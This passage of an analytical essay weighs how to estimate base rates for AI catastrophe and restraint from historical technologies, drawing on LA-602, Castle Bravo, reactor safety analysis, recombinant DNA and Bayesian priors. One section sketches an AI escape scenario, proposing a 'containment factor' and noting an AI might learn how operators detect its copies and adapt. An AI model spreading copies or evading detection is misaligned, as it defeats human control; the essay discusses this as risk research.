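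It is also impossible to check who is good at making that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and one who is just as good but never gives a number below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A strong record of forecasting elections and wars is therefore little reason to trust someone's estimate that an AI extinction scenario has a 1 in 500 chance rather than 1 in 50,000.

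A forecaster can make the score depend less on beliefs about AI's motives by asking only what AI could do if it tried, as RAND's team did. The score would still depend on how much access to weapons and laboratories an AI could plausibly get.

The second step fails for some forecasts. Forecasting whether governments will hold back from building dangerous AI means predicting a political decision. The harm AI could do is an input to that prediction, just as a storm's strength is an input to predicting whether a town will evacuate. Governments' beliefs about AI's ceiling probably matter more to their decision than the actual ceiling does.

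The third step is too sweeping, because some of the evidence about AI's ceiling comes from people who didn't start from an estimate of AI catastrophe, such as the trial of beginners in a biology laboratory and the estimates of how much greenhouse gas would make the planet uninhabitable. But this evidence mostly concerns weapons and hazards that AI might make available. Much less of it supports the claim that an AI could take control of people, so the charge of circularity is strongest against scores that depend on that claim.

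Even a badly chosen score doesn't fully determine the base rate. The score sets how much the nuclear record counts, but it can't change that record, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A forecaster who scores AI high out of fear, and so relies on the nuclear record, may get a lower rate of catastrophe than they expected. That couldn't happen if the conclusion merely repeated the assumption.

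A forecaster can also avoid circular reasoning by stating the result conditionally, giving one base rate if AI's ceiling score is 9.9 and another if it is 4. This takes no position on the ceiling, and it is most useful when the two base rates are close, because the dispute then hardly matters. When they are far apart, a policymaker who needs a single number still has to make the disputed judgement about how likely each ceiling is.

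### Low scores and missing scores

Someone who gives AI a low score can assume their conclusion just as much as the person who started with 9.9. For example, a person who thinks mass death from AI is science fiction might give AI a 4, find that it resembles the internet, see no mass death in the internet's history and feel reassured. Yudkowsky's blogger did something similar by placing AI among beliefs that had supposedly all proved false.

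Leaving the ceiling out doesn't make the forecast neutral either. A forecaster using the three remaining attributes in Vermeer's table might code AI as dual-use, hard to build and dependent on physical assets such as chips. If the internet's falling barriers to entry count as half a difference and every attribute is equally important, the similarity weights are 1 for nuclear technology, 0.61 for the internet, and 0.24 each for encryption and genetic engineering. The internet gets 29% of the total weight, although nobody has asked whether AI could do more harm than the internet. Leaving out an attribute sets its importance to zero in the formula, and it seems very unlikely that the worst harm a technology can do has no bearing on how its history turns out.

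The judgement is therefore unavoidable, but people have had to make similar ones before, and in some cases they found evidence that did not depend on their existing fears.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat the air further out, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, concluded that only further experiments could confirm this. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so when the scientists tested the first bomb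 in July 1945, they could not call ignition impossible.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument a year later in a secret report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The report's safety factor compares the two:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

Above 1, the reaction dies out. Because the three did not know the true fusion rate, they deliberately assumed a dangerously high one, based on the physical size of the nuclei. Even at that rate, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could reach the most worrying temperatures. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that fusion was less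 likely than the report had assumed.

This ceiling estimate wasn't circular, because people could accept its equation whether they expected the world to burn or found the idea ridiculous. It used a pessimistic value for the unknown quantity, so an error was likely to be on the safe side, and an experiment could have proved the estimate wrong.

The estimate was less secure than people often suppose. The historian behind the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that LA-602 ends by leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommends more work. It is also unclear whether the scientists had used the same reasoning before the first test. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater before that test because the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out ignition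 of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

LA-602 also examined only one way for a bomb to kill everyone. It warned briefly that shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide, but it did not consider soot from burning cities. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, had worried about this sort of gap before the underwater bomb tests of 1946, warning that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what might happen in completely new territory.

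### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as roughly 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the designers had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would react.

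The designers had also estimated a maximum. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the true yield was almost twice their maximum. This shows that a calculated ceiling can be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom, who wrote that for unlikely but severe risks, the chance of an error in the assessment often matters more than the calculated risk.

Castle Bravo's error was small in terms of ceiling scores, however. Even if deaths rose in direct proportion to yield, a 15-megaton bomb would score only 0.4 points higher than a 6-megaton one. People's scores for AI differ by as much as six points. If anyone could calculate AI's ceiling with an error no larger than Castle Bravo's, the result would settle most of that dispute.

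The fallout forecast was a worse failure. The test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, show that the winds were close to the forecast, though people often blame an unexpected change in the wind. The forecasters had not properly accounted for debris that rose into the stratosphere and came down over the inhabited islands.

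Months before the test, scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and their map showed the inhabited atolls well away from the danger. When they redid the map after the test with the true yield, the atolls still appeared safe, so the yield error did not explain why the map was wrong. The Nevada explosion was thousands of times smaller and was over dry desert rather than wet coral. The planners knew this and had little confidence in the map.

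Safety tests on current AI models could fail in the same way, by missing a kind of harm that appears only in a stronger system.

### The maximum credible accident

The US Atomic Energy Commission began judging the safety of nuclear reactors when there was almost no record of accidents. Teller chaired its first safety committee, which proposed keeping people away from a reactor by a distance that depended on its power:

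distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculates that a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, where the government made plutonium, needed a five-mile exclusion zone. The Hanford reactors' zones extended beyond the boundary of the huge site, so the committee had to look for something more practical.

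Regulators settled on what they called the maximum credible accident. *Book Review*, a review of the history *Safe Enough?*, says they thought up the worst thing that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that it wouldn't harm the public. In Bartel's examples, losing the outside power supply was credible, but a meteor hitting the plant was not. This was very close to scoring a destructive ceiling while counting only events above some unstated level of plausibility.

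Critics have said that a "credible" accident really meant one the safeguards could contain. If so, the reasoning was circular, because the safeguards would pass any test that regulators set. The record supports part of this criticism. Bartel writes that designers aimed to make a catastrophe "incredible", so adding a safeguard could remove an accident from consideration. Standard safety analyses usually left out the worst cases, in which the core melts and breaches the containment building. Mounfield notes in *Safety Issues Siting Nuclear Power Plants* that ideas of the maximum credible accident varied somewhat with reactor type, though that could also be because the reactors had different hazards.

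None of this shows that regulators deliberately chose accidents they could handle. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study of a major accident at a civilian reactor, with alarmingly high estimates of the damage. An agency determined to hide the worst case would hardly have published it. There may have been some resistance to criticism in Britain, but the evidence here is one engineer's recollection. In a comment on NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the engineer says that editors at the UK Atomic Energy Authority delayed a 1968 paper because it was going to criticise the American approach.

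The same circular reasoning could easily appear in scoring AI. A developer might call a takeover implausible because its safeguards would prevent one, therefore give AI a low ceiling score, and then cite that score as evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Scoring the system without its safeguards avoids this.

Engineers eventually moved away from the single worst case. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small failures, estimating each one and combining them. For a chain of three failures:

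P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

General Electric gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months. Its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, the failure data did not suit the method, and the statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields. The approach revived in the 1960s, when the nuclear industry borrowed fault trees from missile engineering. These diagrams show which combinations of small failures would cause a large one.

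A team of more than 50 then spent three years applying these methods to whole reactors, and the NRC published the result, WASH-1400, in 1975. In this kind of analysis, called probabilistic risk assessment, analysts identify what can go wrong and estimate how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They don't have to draw a line between credible and incredible accidents, because an unlikely accident stays in the analysis with a low probability.

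WASH-1400 was heavily criticized. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations among the report's faults. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, only a major reactor accident restored the work's reputation. But the NRC now uses the report's method widely.

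AI forecasters could likewise replace a single ceiling score with a probability for each level of harm, but they would face the same problems as General Electric. Reactor analysts could collect failure rates for valves and pumps, but no such data exist for humanity's attempts to stop a hostile AI. Carlsmith's six claims form a chain much like the one proposed in 1953, and the probabilities for the later steps are judgements.

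### Recombinant DNA and scoring without hindsight

In the early 1970s, researchers paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, for fear of a cancer-causing microbe. According to Vermeer, the 140 or so people at the 1975 Asilomar Conference, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, agreed that the research should continue with restrictions.

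The feared epidemic never came. Authorities relaxed many of the restrictions within a few years, and by the early 1980s drug companies were making human insulin in modified bacteria. Someone scoring recombinant DNA in 1985 would have given it a much lower ceiling than someone scoring it in 1974. The score later rose again, because newer techniques for altering organisms led to today's worries about engineered pandemics and mirror life. The nuclear score also fell and then rose. The figures in this table are rough guesses for illustration.

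| Technology and date | Worst outcome under serious discussion | Ceiling score |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | The atmosphere burns and kills all 2.3 billion people then alive | 9.4 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | A war with the few bombs then available | About 6 |
| Nuclear weapons, mid-1980s | Nuclear winter | Above 9 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An escaped microbe causes cancer | 6 or more |
| Recombinant DNA, mid-1980s | A laboratory accident | 1–2 |
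| Genetic engineering, 2024 | Mirror life or an engineered pandemic | Up to 9.9 |

A forecaster therefore has to choose a scoring date for each past technology as well as for AI. Ex ante coding means scoring a technology by what informed people could have believed before its effects were known. This is the fairest way to compare past technologies with AI, which forecasters can only score in advance. It also keeps false alarms in the record. For example, recombinant DNA scored as of 1974 counts as a technology that people had reason to fear but that did not cause the disaster they feared.

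Ex ante coding can also work in the other direction. Vermeer explains that the internet's developers largely didn't foresee dangers to human safety or national security, so the "No" for its risks is correct for the early years, regardless of later cyberattacks. People have worried about AI's dangers from the start, so on this attribute AI is closer to recombinant DNA than to the internet.

Freitas-Groff tried a version of ex ante coding for human extinction. He listed inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he combined that record with a prior, a starting estimate that gives extinction a 50% chance before counting any cases. After n feared inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is:

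p = 1 / (2 + 2n)

Counting about 80 inventions separately, he got a 0.6% chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention. Grouping them into nine categories gave 5%. For a third estimate, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past. This gave 6.3%, equivalent to about seven cases. The results differ by a factor of ten because of how he counted the inventions. He expects all of them to be too high, since the prior starts at 50% and leaves out everything else we know, such as how long humans have survived.

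His method still involves some hindsight. He included an invention if he could construct a story in which it caused a catastrophe, and a story that occurs to someone in the 2020s may not have occurred to anyone at the time. He acknowledges that the definition is subjective. Looking for fears in documents from the period would be better, but experts disagreed then too. Some critics of the pause on recombinant DNA called it overcautious or sensational. Historians are also more likely to remember fears that led to a famous conference, so a list of feared technologies will probably omit many false alarms.

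### What an independent limit on AI would need

For biological misuse, AI is a little like recombinant DNA in the 1970s, because researchers can run experiments to test how much models help, and some fears may prove exaggerated. The claim that developers can contain their own systems is closer to the maximum credible accident, since the same people often describe the worst case and design the protection against it. The claim that AI could overpower humanity has no good equivalent among these cases. It is as extreme as the fear of burning the atmosphere, but researchers have no agreed equation for testing it.

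A limit that could persuade both sides would need a measurable quantity that the harm depends on, and pessimistic values for anything unknown. An experiment would have to be able to prove the limit wrong. There would also need to be a convincing reason to think that no other route leads to greater harm. LA-602 did well on the first three requirements but not on the fourth.

Asteroids come closest to meeting all of these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and they can separately estimate the energy that would cause a global catastrophe. Freitas-Groff attempted something similar with a database of AI incidents. His estimates of the chance that one would kill 8 billion people ranged from zero to about 0.1% over 50 years, and he called the method tenuous and the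 fit poor. AI incidents so far have had many different causes, and there is little reason to think that a takeover would be a larger version of incidents such as a chatbot giving bad advice.

Partial limits are more realistic. An escaped AI needs computers to run on, and it can keep spreading only if it gains access to them faster than people shut it out. Researchers could define a ratio much like the one in LA-602:

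containment factor = rate at which operators remove copies / rate at which copies spread

If the ratio stayed above 1 under pessimistic assumptions, the escaped AI would die out. Researchers could measure both rates on isolated networks, and people with opposite views about AI could agree on what result they expected. The test would not measure harm done before the last copy was gone, and it would not apply to an AI that people chose to keep running.

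A capable AI might find out how its operators detect copies and change its behaviour, whereas nitrogen in the atmosphere could not respond to the physicists' assumptions. No experiment can remove this difference, so researchers would have to measure the ratio with a system that was trying to lower it, and repeat the test for each more capable model.

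## How the score changes the base rate for catastrophe

Nobody has calculated a limit for AI like the one physicists calculated for a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to use a disputed score. The score matters most for human extinction, which no technology has ever caused.

### A rate from no events

The similarity-weighted average fails for extinction because the outcome yᵢ is 0 for every past technology, so p is 0 whatever ceiling anyone gives AI. Few people would accept that something can't happen just because it never has. Forecasters can get a more sensible answer by combining the record with a prior, as Freitas-Groff did for feared inventions.

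He used the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It spreads probability over every possible value of θ, the unknown share of feared inventions that cause extinction:

density at θ = 1 / (π√(θ(1 − θ)))

The average of this distribution is 50%, but values near 0 and 1 get more weight than values in the middle. Its main attraction is consistency, because a statistician who works with odds instead of probabilities will reach the same answer. Statisticians also call it Beta(0.5, 0.5). The two numbers act like imaginary earlier cases, so the forecaster starts as if they had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n real cases with k extinctions, the estimate for the next case is:

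p = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no extinctions, this becomes the earlier formula, 1/(2n + 2). One harmless invention lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%, and ten lower it to 4.5%.

The table below shows Freitas-Groff's results for the first ten years after an invention and the number of cases the formula implies. The last column gives the extinction rate at which there would be a 1% chance of a record with no extinctions.

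| Method of counting | Estimated chance of extinction | Implied number of cases | Rate that would need 1-in-100 luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of feared inventions | 4.5% | 10 | 37% |
| Individual feared inventions | 0.5% | About 91 | 5% |
| Today's share of feared technologies, applied to the past | 5.9% | About 7.5 | 46% |

His fifty-year estimates are only slightly higher. The formula has no term for time, and the small difference seems to come from leaving out inventions less than fifty years old.

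Ten cases establish little, as the last column shows. Even if 37% of feared inventions ended humanity, ten in a row would turn out harmless about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff regards the figures in that column as definite upper bounds and the main estimates as possible upper bounds. He gives this class much less weight than the comparison with more capable species, even though he thinks this may be the class AI most obviously belongs to.

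Another of his classes suggests that the main estimates are too high. It contains extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, whose likelihood researchers have estimated in other ways. The average chance of extinction in that class is about 0.005% over fifty years, against 3.9% for feared inventions. Much of this 700-fold gap probably comes from the prior.

### A high score makes the class smaller

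Freitas-Groff's formula can show how sorting his inventions by ceiling score would change the chance of extinction, though he did not sort them that way himself. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a score near the maximum and accepts only nuclear and biological weapons as comparable. With n = 2, the chance of extinction is 16.7%. If another forecaster thinks AI is an ordinary technology and compares it with a thousand major technologies, the chance is 0.05%, more than 300 times lower.

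Neither reference class contains an extinction, so the higher score raises the base rate only by removing harmless cases. People usually narrow a reference class to see whether the rate differs in the smaller group. For example, a surgeon who looks only at patients over 80 may find that a larger share of them died, and so learn something about age. Looking only at nuclear and biological weapons gives no such evidence, because it leaves fewer cases and still no extinctions.

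The choice of prior also matters, but much less. A uniform prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, which is like starting with one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival. After n harmless cases, the estimate is 1/(n + 2).

| Class | Cases | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and biological weapons | 2 | 16.7% | 25% |
| Feared inventions, by today's share | 7.5 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
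| Feared inventions, by category | 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Feared inventions, individually | 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| A thousand major technologies | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The uniform prior at most doubles the estimate. There is no extinction in the record that could show which prior is better.

A forecaster could avoid choosing between two and a thousand cases by replacing n with the sum of the similarity weights. Suppose that two past technologies score 9.9, 998 score 3, and each point of difference adds 1 to the distance. If AI scores 9.9, the 998 low-scoring cases together count as about one full case, so the total is 3 and the chance of extinction is 12.5%. If AI scores 3, the chance is 0.05% again. If AI scores 6.5, it is not close to any past technology, so the total is about 30 and the chance is 1.6%.

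In this version, an AI that differed enough from every past technology would have a total weight near zero, and the formula would give it a 50% chance of causing extinction. That 50% is just the prior and contains no information about AI. The 16.7% estimate adds only two harmless cases to that prior. High rates from small classes therefore mostly reflect a lack of relevant evidence, and a forecaster should not present them as findings from the history of dangerous weapons.

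### Averaging over the dispute

Someone who is unsure about AI's ceiling might try to average the two results. If q is the probability that AI belongs with nuclear and biological weapons, the chance of extinction is:

p = q × 16.7% + (1 − q) × 0.05%

| Probability that AI belongs in the small class (q) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 15% |

The second term is so small that the answer is close to one-sixth of q. Two people who put q at 10% and 50% disagree by a factor of five about AI's ceiling, and the calculation barely narrows that gap, since their estimates of the probability of extinction still differ by a factor of almost five. If they chose q based on how likely they already thought extinction was, the result is also circular.

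The second term is slightly odd because AI cannot plausibly kill everyone if its ceiling score is 3 or 4. The remaining 0.05% is left over from the prior. Without the second term, the estimate is the chance that AI has a very high ceiling, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. Carlsmith's argument has the same structure, with more steps.

The one-sixth figure is no more certain than q. If a forecaster replaced it with the 0.005% that Freitas-Groff found for known extinction threats, the rate in the small class would be lower than in the large one, and raising q would reduce the estimated chance of extinction. But averaging the two rates makes little sense, because the small class's estimate is based on evidence and the large class's comes mostly from the prior. The result therefore wouldn't show that a higher ceiling makes AI safer.

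### Thresholds that past events have crossed

Forecasters can rely less on a prior if they choose a threshold that some events have crossed. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. That would be about 80 million people today, a score of 7.9. He found 11 such events since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that level, an event ten times as severe is about ten times as rare. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity therefore has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over the next 25 years.

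Steinhardt's full list, which goes back further, has 17 events: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. He argues that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe of this size, so being new can't by itself raise a technology's risk far above the base rate. Forecasters should instead look for features that a technology shares with past causes of catastrophe. AI has several. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, like a new pathogen, and groups of AI systems might coordinate and seek power, as armies do.

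This is a promising alternative to the ceiling score, because it chooses comparable cases by how they do harm, and some of those cases did cause catastrophes. But the 2% annual rate covers all wars, famines and epidemics together. Most new pathogens and armies kill far fewer people, so the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe is much lower, and the list of disasters doesn't give that chance.

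Whether technology has caused a catastrophe also depends on how people attribute deaths. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, many of them with bombers, artillery and other industrial weapons. Steinhardt counts it as a war, not a technological catastrophe. To be consistent, a forecaster who counts harm from other weapons toward the worst harm AI could do should also attribute at least some of those deaths to the technologies that made them possible. The record would then contain at least one technological catastrophe.

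At a lower threshold, even the smallest class contains an event. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed more than 100,000 people, which no known biological attack has done. With one event in two cases, the Jeffreys formula gives a 50% chance that the next such technology will kill at least 100,000 people in one episode. If five of the thousand major technologies have done so, the formula gives 0.55% for that class. The classes then differ by a factor of about 90 instead of 330, and part of the difference comes from an actual event, though only one. If the forecaster raises the threshold to 250,000 deaths, which is above most estimates for the two cities, the small class has no events again and its rate falls back to 16.7%.

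### Base rates for nuclear war

Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear weapons could cross the threshold, but estimates of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is vary. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2024), asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which summarises the results, defines a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths. The experts put the chance at 5%, the superforecasters at 1%, and the general public at 10%.

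The Jeffreys formula gives a comparison figure if each year counts as one case. By the end of 2024, 79 years had passed since the bombings without a nuclear catastrophe, so the chance for the next year was about 0.6%. Updating after each further year without one gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe by 2045, close to the public's estimate. The experts and superforecasters presumably used other evidence, such as why past crises did not lead to war.

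In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of forecasters estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, which they thought was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. More specific questions can produce far more disagreement. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London within a month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

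None of this disagreement is about the worst possible harm. A nuclear war could clearly kill 10 million people with or without a nuclear winter, so raising the nuclear score from 8 to 9.8 wouldn't change these forecasts. The same should be true of AI at lower thresholds. Two people who agree that AI could plausibly kill a million people can forecast that event without settling whether AI could kill billions. The score affects their forecast only if they use it to choose which past cases to count.

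### Expected deaths

The ceiling matters much more for expected harm, because very large events can dominate an average even when they are rare. Suppose that harmful AI events follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the value that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism. Unlike their curve, this one has a minimum of L deaths and a maximum of H. The average then has a simple form:

mean deaths per event = √(L × H)

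The table compares two ceilings, with L = 1,000 in both cases.

| | Ceiling of 8 million deaths (score 6.9) | Ceiling of 8 billion deaths (score 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths per event | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Chance that an event kills more than a million people | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Mean deaths per event | 89,000 | 2.8 million |

Raising the ceiling score by three points hardly changes the typical event and makes an event with a million deaths about one and a half times as likely. But it multiplies expected deaths by 32, or by about 3.2 for each point.

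With the higher ceiling, about two-thirds of expected deaths come from events that kill more than 800 million people, but only about 1 event in 1,300 is that large. People could therefore record hundreds of AI incidents without learning which ceiling is right, even though the higher one implies 32 times as much expected harm.

War has a similar problem. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The power law that best fits the largest has an exponent of about 0.63 to 0.67. With any exponent of 1 or below, a power law without a maximum has an infinite mean, which is impossible for war because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set H at 7.2 billion, the population they used for 2015, and transformed each death toll y:

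z = L − H × log((H − y) / (H − L))

For nearly all wars, z is almost the same as y, but it grows without limit as y approaches the whole population. This let Cirillo and Taleb fit z with standard methods for data that have no maximum, then convert the result back into a finite average for y.

With death tolls scaled to today's population, recorded conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths killed 18 million people on average. The estimated true average is 37 million, about twice as high. The recorded average is too low because the data are missing the rare wars that would raise it most. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average is at least three times the recorded one.

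When Cirillo and Taleb raised H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, their estimate rose only from 37 million to 40 million. They concluded that the exact ceiling does not matter as long as its order of magnitude stays the same. That conclusion is useful for war, where few people would propose a maximum as low as 9 million, since the Second World War killed about 73 million. But for AI, people disagree about the order of magnitude itself. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponents, raising the ceiling a thousandfold multiplies the mean by about 10 to 13, which is less than the 32 in the table but still makes the ceiling one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

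In their data, wars that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average, and the individual gaps differed from that average by a mean of 114 years. Seventy years without such a war would therefore be weak evidence that large wars have become rarer, and advanced AI has existed for much less time than that.

### What humanity's survival proves

Freitas-Groff's formula counts every feared invention that humanity survived as evidence of safety. But nobody would have survived an extinction to record it, so the record would contain none, however dangerous the inventions were. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this gap in the record, which they call the anthropic shadow, makes historical estimates of the worst risks too low.

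In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share that had the catastrophe is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Only 1 in 11 of the worlds that still have people would have had the eruption, so the risk would appear 5.5 times lower than it is. As the chance of survival falls towards zero, the error grows without limit. They conclude that people should have no confidence in a probability based on history if the event would certainly kill everyone.

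On this view, our survival is weaker evidence the closer a technology's ceiling is to extinction. A war that killed half of humanity would still leave four billion observers, so the correction would be tiny. It becomes large only when hardly anyone would survive, and the ceiling score is too coarse to show where that happens because scores barely differ at that level. If surviving past inventions counts for nothing, n in the Jeffreys formula is effectively zero, and the chance of extinction is 50% however many technologies the forecaster compares AI with.

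Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors will usually find fewer catastrophes in their past than the real risk would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel.

Extending the volcanic example from one period to many shows how. Suppose people find two eruptions in the past 22 periods, a rate of 1 in 11. Survivors on a planet with a true rate of 50% would typically find about two as well. However, inhabitants of such a planet would survive all 22 periods only about once in 500,000 tries, compared with about 15% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 11. The lower rate is therefore a much better explanation of what the survivors see.

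In Thomas's analogy, Jacob tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads, and his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about the frequency of eruptions from the fact that none was fatal. This holds even though a fatal eruption would have left nobody to count. A Martian who watched Earth from a safe distance would have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate.

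Crisford makes a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he describes himself as extremely uncertain. In his best example, a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must choose a gun for a second round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence that the player has the safer gun. If it weren't, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round.

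Crisford could preserve the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that each observer is a random draw from those alive when their planet is one particular age. If the draw is from a wider group, such as everyone who ever lives on those planets, the cancellation returns. One commenter replied that people can't learn anything from their own existence because they could never have observed the alternative. This is hard to reconcile with the two guns, since a player who reasoned that way would usually die.

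Thomas and Crisford have the better argument, so forecasters can keep counting harmless inventions as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards anyway, and pointed out that deep history provides little evidence about dangers people create. The record of those dangers is short. If nuclear weapons had carried a 5% chance of ending humanity every year since 1945, people would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long. With a 1% annual chance, they would have had about a 44% chance, so their survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

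## How the score changes the base rate for restraint

One reason people have survived nuclear weapons is that governments have held back from using them since 1945. Restraint means forgoing, limiting or not using a technology that one could have had, and forecasters can use ceiling scores to estimate how likely restraint is for AI. Restraint is easier to forecast than extinction in one way, because it has happened many times, so forecasters don't need a prior to get an estimate above zero. But people often disagree about whether a past case was restraint, while they agree on what extinction is.

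### A worked example with six technologies

The table gives six technologies rough ceiling scores for illustration. Suppose a forecaster counts the three weapons as restrained and the three civilian technologies as unrestrained. Each point of difference in score adds 1 to the distance between two technologies, and no other attribute affects it.

| Technology | Ceiling score | Restrained? | Weight if AI scores 9 | Weight if AI scores 3 |
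|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9 | Yes | 1 | 0.002 |
| Biological weapons | 9 | Yes | 1 | 0.002 |
| Chemical weapons | 6 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear power | 5 | No | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Electricity | 3 | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Internet | 2 | No | 0.001 | 0.37 |

The estimated chance of restraint is the restrained technologies' share of the total weight. If AI scores 9, that share is 2.05 out of 2.07, or about 99%. If AI scores 3, the share is 0.055 out of 1.56, or about 4%. A forecaster who compromises on 6 gets 72%, mostly because of one case, chemical weapons.

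Even if AI's score stays at 9, the estimate depends on how the forecaster codes the outcomes. A stricter forecaster might code nuclear weapons as unrestrained because several countries built them, which would lower the estimate to 51%. If the forecaster also codes biological weapons as unrestrained, because the Soviet Union developed them after signing a treaty against them, the estimate falls to 2%. Together, these two yes-or-no judgements lower the estimate more than reducing AI's score from 9 to 3 does.

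The forecast is fragile because nuclear and biological weapons have 97% of the weight when AI scores 9. A better formula wouldn't help much, since so few technologies in history could kill a billion people. The forecaster has to look closely at what people held back from doing in those two cases.

### What people have held back from

Attempts to stop countries from building any nuclear weapons failed. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when such radical proposals got serious attention. But the Cold War was beginning, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy didn't prevent this either. The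 physicist Leo Szilard had limited success at best in persuading colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, and Soviet spies got into the American bomb project.

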